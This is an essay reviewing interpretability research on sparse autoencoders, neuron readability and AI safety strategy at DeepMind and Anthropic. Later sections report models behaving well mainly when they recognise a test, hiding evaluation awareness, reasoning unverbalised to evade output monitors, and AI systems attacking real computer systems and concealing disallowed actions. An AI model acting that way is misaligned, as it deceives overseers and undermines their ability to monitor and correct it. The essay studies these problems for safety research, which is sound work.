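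Smith and colleagues deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders because of this result and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They did not consider this result enough to change course on its own. They planned to continue interpretability research by studying differences between models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before they answer. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) set out a wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

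The team still defended using autoencoders to explore unexplained behaviour and find faults in datasets. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, so the winning linear probes had benefited from the autoencoders.

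Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder would perform best at this task. "Harmful intent" may depend on many concepts at once, in which case a few latents would not capture it. Accidental patterns may also have latents as clean as the relevant ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on those patterns. The test is good evidence that these autoencoders were the worse tool for this task, but weaker evidence about whether their latents match the concepts the model uses.

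### More tasks and stronger baselines

A single task may be unrepresentative, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They tested standard conditions and four others in which meaningful latents ought to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The rival methods were logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

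When many methods are compared, one will often score best by luck. So where they could, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, scored it on separate test data, and checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the candidates raised the score. Under standard conditions, an autoencoder probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes didn't raise the average score when data were scarce or classes were unequal either. In the other two conditions, validation data were no longer reliable for choosing a method, so the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe was no better when some labels were wrong, and often worse when the test data differed from the training data.

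One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text, and it did not respond to the French phrase. The latent was closer to a detector for an English phrase than for the concept of a living room, although its automatic label was "mentions of living rooms".

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can create a positive result. An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. On 60 of the datasets, using these values raised the autoencoder probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% against baseline probes that used only the last token. The win rate fell to 8.7% when the baseline probes could also use the whole text.

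The result most favourable to autoencoders came from a well-known grammar dataset. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and 25% of the labels were wrong according to a vote among three language models. Logistic regression could also find these errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because a probe on a single latent has little capacity to fit wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, not a wholesale critique of autoencoders.

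Researchers had already found readable latents on transformers with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues also questioned the usual tests, but they kept the transformer trained and made part of the *autoencoder* random. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the weights that determine when each latent responds stayed fixed at random values. In a third, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In the main comparison, these baselines scored 0.87 on how well a language model could describe the latents, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

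The match in fact editing depends on the third version, which can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to that feature. The fully frozen versions scored only 0.57 to 0.63 on editing. They came close on probing, where a large dictionary will contain some latents that correlate with a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

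### Finding concepts nobody specified

In the DeepMind test and in most of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, the researcher knew the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that this explains the failures. A probe on a reconstruction can't have more information than a probe on the original activation, and someone who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can ask it to. Probing activations and prompting are less useful to someone who doesn't yet know which concept to look for. An autoencoder supplies a long list of candidates, which the researcher can search for those that fit.

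For example, researchers studying what makes people click on news headlines trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from prompting a language model or from standard text analysis, and raters found them more helpful. A second study, with the same lead author, applied this approach to human ratings of chatbot answers and found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject those that stressed environmental sustainability. Faulty latents do less damage in such work because researchers can check each hypothesis by labelling the headlines directly, without using the latents.

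These successes show that autoencoders are useful for studying text, but they provide little evidence about whether latents are the concepts a model computes with. The questions were about headlines or ratings, and any good list of candidates would have worked. Peng and colleagues' other main example is more relevant to the original hope. When a model had to rhyme with "grab it", researchers using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder found that a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and intervention experiments supported this interpretation.

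Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the most important problems may involve concepts that are already known. Sparse autoencoders also face a newer competitor at discovering unknown concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The method helped Anthropic's auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

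### Were neurons readable all along?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons looked unreadable. In early 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as autoencoder latents. That October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misdiagnosed superposition.

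Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the original evidence with Chris Olah in 2019. It was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example.

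Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, smaller versions should have neurons that mix more of them. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata found that smaller networks instead had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

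Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to neurons that grow by association. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one theme or several. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough indication and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

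Superposition and polysemanticity are different, so readable neurons would not settle the question of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, such as when features are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Superposition can also occur without polysemanticity. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, and a large model has far more neurons across its layers than the residual stream has dimensions, so those directions can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a clear role. DeepMind used its autoencoders to try to untangle the residual stream, and that problem may remain even if the neurons are readable.

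Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found readable patterns in random directions, which showed that such a pattern is weak evidence for a meaningful unit. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, used stricter tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. In each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

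They also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text similar to what the neuron responds to. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from the ablation. This shows the descriptions capture much of what the rest of the network uses, at least when the neuron fires strongly.

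In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron *adds* to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions. They identified the contributions with a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The method finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, so it may miss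 contributions that no word describes.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons therefore share the main weakness of autoencoders, which is that they do worse than classifiers trained on labelled data when the concept is known, but they don't require a second network.

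### How many neurons, and on which texts?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it needs many more of them. The trend is the same but weaker in the other model families without mixture-of-experts layers.

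| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The figure of 320 out of 4,096 neurons also excludes an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When inneratom-ai included that expert, it found that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. That may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues used, where a token's identity has less influence on routing.

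These counts rule out the idea that sparse neurons would make a complete account of a large model's next word short. No one could follow an account that covers 286,000 neurons, even if each had a clear description. Single neurons may still be readable, and the counts don't measure the size of an explanation for one behaviour, which may involve only a small fraction of the neurons that the model needs to predict text in general.

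In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the Goodfire results depend on the prompts and documents used to produce them, and that the purpose of interpretability is to predict what models do in unfamiliar situations. The post calls for tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on nonsense, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, on system prompts and on jailbreaks. BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning until Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the dataset, and DeepMind's sparse probes were nearly perfect until the prompts changed. A neuron's description could fail in the same way, including on jailbreaks, where a safety team would most need it to be accurate.

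## Whether the research makes AI safer

A theory of impact explains how a line of research would lead to a good outcome, in this case safer AI. Mechanistic interpretability has had one from early on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021), which testingthewaters quotes, set out to reverse engineer transformers, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Elhage and colleagues hoped this would help explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. By 2023 this hope had drawn open criticism, including Segerie's essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

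### Four ways it might help

The main ways interpretability could make AI safer differ in how much of a model researchers would have to understand. Certifying that a model is safe requires the most understanding. A certificate has to cover every input the model might receive, including those an attacker designs, so any unexplained part of the network could undermine it. Detecting deception requires only a reliable sign in the activations that the model is misleading someone.

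Auditing and debugging require even less. An auditor looks for problems before a company releases a model, or works out why a known problem occurred. Even one confirmed example is useful, and the auditor can often confirm it by other means. Basic science is the least directly connected to safety. Researchers study how networks represent things and generalise, and expect later safety methods to draw on what they learn, but cannot say which ones.

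Researchers can also use a model's internals to change its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats this control separately from monitoring and auditing, which include watching a model in real time and searching for inputs that cause unsafe outputs.

Illusions and non-identifiability matter more for certification than for auditing. An auditor who tests a false explanation and drops it has only lost some time, but a certificate based on one may be worthless, and nobody would know until the model failed.

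### Could anyone understand a whole model?

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a greater focus on the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that the field should get fewer resources and that safety plans should assume it will fail. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

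1. A useful explanation of a model has to be short enough for a person to grasp.
2. Nobody can compress a large model's behaviour that far without losing what matters.
3. So attempts to understand large models from their neurons and circuits upwards will fail.

For the second premise, they point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, at least a billion times the size of a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Compression also tends to drop rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

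The first premise is true of some uses and false of others. No engineer holds a whole operating system in mind, yet engineers find bugs in operating systems because they can look up the part that matters. This is much harder in neural networks, which don't come with documentation or clean boundaries between parts. But the difficulty then is finding the relevant part and showing that the rest doesn't interfere, rather than the limits of human memory.

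The second premise looks strong for a complete account of a model, because a large model needs so many neurons for each token. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article on Cammarata's essay, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. It is unclear how to measure that percentage, but few people in the field would claim to be close to a complete account.

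In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to this kind of pessimism by arguing that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and biologists are not discouraged. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks networks are beyond investigation, since researchers can repeat any experiment on them exactly. But it leaves the second premise unanswered, because a closed, deterministic system can still have no short description, as with a table of a billion random numbers. Potts concedes that current approaches may not deliver the needed insights, but is optimistic that researchers will find others that do.

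The point about rare cases seems to me the hardest part of the argument to answer, at least for certification.

An explanation that correctly predicted a model's behaviour on 99.9% of requests would be an excellent scientific result. But if the model handled a million requests a day, the explanation would still be wrong about a thousand of them, and attackers would look for those requests.

The premises don't support the conclusion for every use of bottom-up work. For example, an auditor who wants to know why a model gave one strange answer doesn't need an account of all its other answers. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. Besides BERT's neuron 221 and sparse autoencoders, they cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the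 task's format changed slightly.

They propose working from the top down instead, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems without tracing molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, and they report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. They accept that an "MRI for AI" would be useful, since a brain scan shows which areas are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so they disagree with Amodei mostly about the level of detail. Working at a higher level doesn't remove the problems with evidence, though, because changing a pattern can alter a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that pattern.

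Potts defends the field's wider record, citing research on attention heads that led to better model designs, but concedes that in August 2025 there was still no success story in safety to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis. Potts thinks someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risk should rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

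### Detecting deception

Deception is the obvious case where behavioural tests might fail, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever its input looked like a test. Anthropic says its methods make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. This is a weaker claim than reliable detection, and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not make detection reliable.

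According to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast, Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Nanda's reason, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, is that models are messy in many ways, and he doesn't expect researchers to understand enough of the mess to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

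If a search finds no deception, either the model is honest or the search missed something. Researchers have seen how easily a search can miss things, since ablating one component at a time can overlook a cause when a backup component takes over. Nanda therefore treats interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

An extra safeguard adds less if it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose one monitor checks a model's outputs, another checks its activations, and each misses 20% of deceptive acts. Together they miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same acts. Activations are worth monitoring because a model may have less control over them than over its words. But a probe trained on examples that people labelled by reading outputs may miss the same acts as the output monitor.

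### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Nanda's team applied the same reasoning to its own research. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering over the previous year and would work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. The team describes this work as broader than mechanistic interpretability and considers the label unimportant.

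The team's main safeguard against self-deception is the proxy task, a measurable task that tracks progress towards a goal nobody can measure directly. Success on a good proxy task would persuade researchers that they had come closer to the goal. The team thinks that, by this standard, it spent much of 2024 on the wrong measure. It had judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller error made possible. The team learned far more from practical tasks, such as the harmful-prompt test in which the autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

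The other rule is to start with the simplest methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and advises researchers to design new methods only after these have failed. It still allows curiosity-driven projects, but with a time limit, a setting likely to be useful, and a proxy task at the end to check the findings.

The team's leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a steering vector for this awareness, a direction in the activations that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. Subtracting it raised the measured rate to about 8%.

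This comes much closer to the success story that Potts lacked four months earlier. A behavioural test had stopped working, and a simple intervention on the model's internals showed that the test's result was misleading. The intervention didn't require finding a circuit, or even explaining how the model recognises a test.

The 8% rate describes the steered model. It matches what the ordinary model would do unobserved only if subtracting the vector removed the awareness and did nothing else. Steering can also damage a model in ways that make it behave worse, so 8% may be too high. One check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether the rate rises as much. The rate without any awareness might also be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly suppressed the awareness.

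### The case for full understanding

Supporters of "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability still want to understand networks completely. They compare pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and can build up a misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger reveals several wrong assumptions at once. They think full understanding would help most when behaviour can't separate two hypotheses, such as whether a model is well-intentioned or only pretending to be. They also expect it to carry over better to future models, because someone who knows why a safety method works has some chance of foreseeing when it will stop working.

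DeepMind's team worries that researchers cannot tell whether they are succeeding without a practical task. Advocates of ambitious interpretability answer that they have good measures. One tests explanations of features by replacing the features' activations with values simulated from the written explanations and measuring how much the model's performance drops. The other, causal scrubbing, tests explanations of circuits by replacing activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

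By the end of 2025, every existing technique scored zero on the strictest versions of these measures. Researchers had to use weaker versions because a score of zero can't show which of two failing methods is better. Tigges and colleagues' simulations of neurons have since made some progress on a version of the first measure.

The best evidence of progress on circuits comes from models that researchers train to have few connections. The 2022 circuit for completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the neurons. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons account for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day. The test of a circuit is also somewhat stricter, because researchers replace everything outside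 it with its average over the model's general training text, while the 2022 study averaged over text from the task alone.

However, these sparse models are new and were built to be easier to read, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find equally small circuits in an existing model. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much less readable than those in the chosen circuits. Supporters propose training "bridges" that link a sparse model's representations to an ordinary model's on a narrow range of text. They also hope to produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to apply what they learn from it to larger models.

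A critic who replied to this case asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that one person could answer any question about a model, it is unattainable, because models absorb more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. If it means that a person could answer any particular question given enough time, they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes the answer. A looser standard, requiring only answers much more robust than pragmatic methods can give, might be attainable. Even this is difficult in practice, because other parts of a network compensate when one is ablated, and some attention heads work against the correct answer. It is also no longer clear how this goal differs from the pragmatic one.

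The objection weakens the case for certification more than the case for the research. The same critic likes most of the ambitious projects, thinks they are more likely to apply to very different future systems, and wants them to continue alongside other work.

### What task scores might crowd out

One commenter on DeepMind's post objected to the pragmatic approach, arguing that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and that they would have done worse science if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years.

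Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that a lot of these could substantially reduce the risk from AI even if none of them solves the problem. Newton and Darwin are also examples selected from the successes. They show that undirected curiosity can lead to enormous advances, but not how often it does, or whether it would do so before AI systems become dangerous. DeepMind's approach leaves some room for curiosity, although a time limit would probably exclude the kind of long, uncertain project the commenter had in mind.

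*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, criticizes researchers for judging interpretability methods against black-box methods, which don't have the same overhead. It argues that work then survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post advises researchers to commit to either understanding or performance because, although a field can in theory judge work by both, performance takes over in practice.

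In DeepMind's harmful-prompt test, for example, a linear probe scored best but explained nothing about how the model recognises harm. If the researchers had wanted only a high score, they would have had no reason to look further. But the comparison also showed that a belief about what autoencoders had captured was false.

The blog post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which it says fails on both counts. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation produced the description, and the model that writes the description may invent thoughts the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. They also tested the autoencoders on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool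 outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. So the method passes a practical test as a source of leads for an auditor to check. The complaint about understanding still stands, and it would matter more if someone used the descriptions to monitor a model without checking them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

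One reason for this research is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic wants to find out why and explain it publicly, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. It also wants to anticipate how training will shape future models' alignment.

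These reasons show that interpretability is needed, but not that current methods can meet the need. Lindsey lists improving, evaluating and deploying the monitoring techniques among the urgent tasks. The team is also continuing some long-term work on the basic science of how models think and generalise.

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and DeepMind no longer centre their work on complete reverse engineering. Both now choose problems based on their relevance to safety, while leaving room for basic science. DeepMind's 2025 list of simple methods to try first includes reading a model's written reasoning, which Lindsey worries is becoming less dependable. If that continues, the simple methods will fail more often, and even a strictly pragmatic team will have to rely more on evidence from the model's activations.
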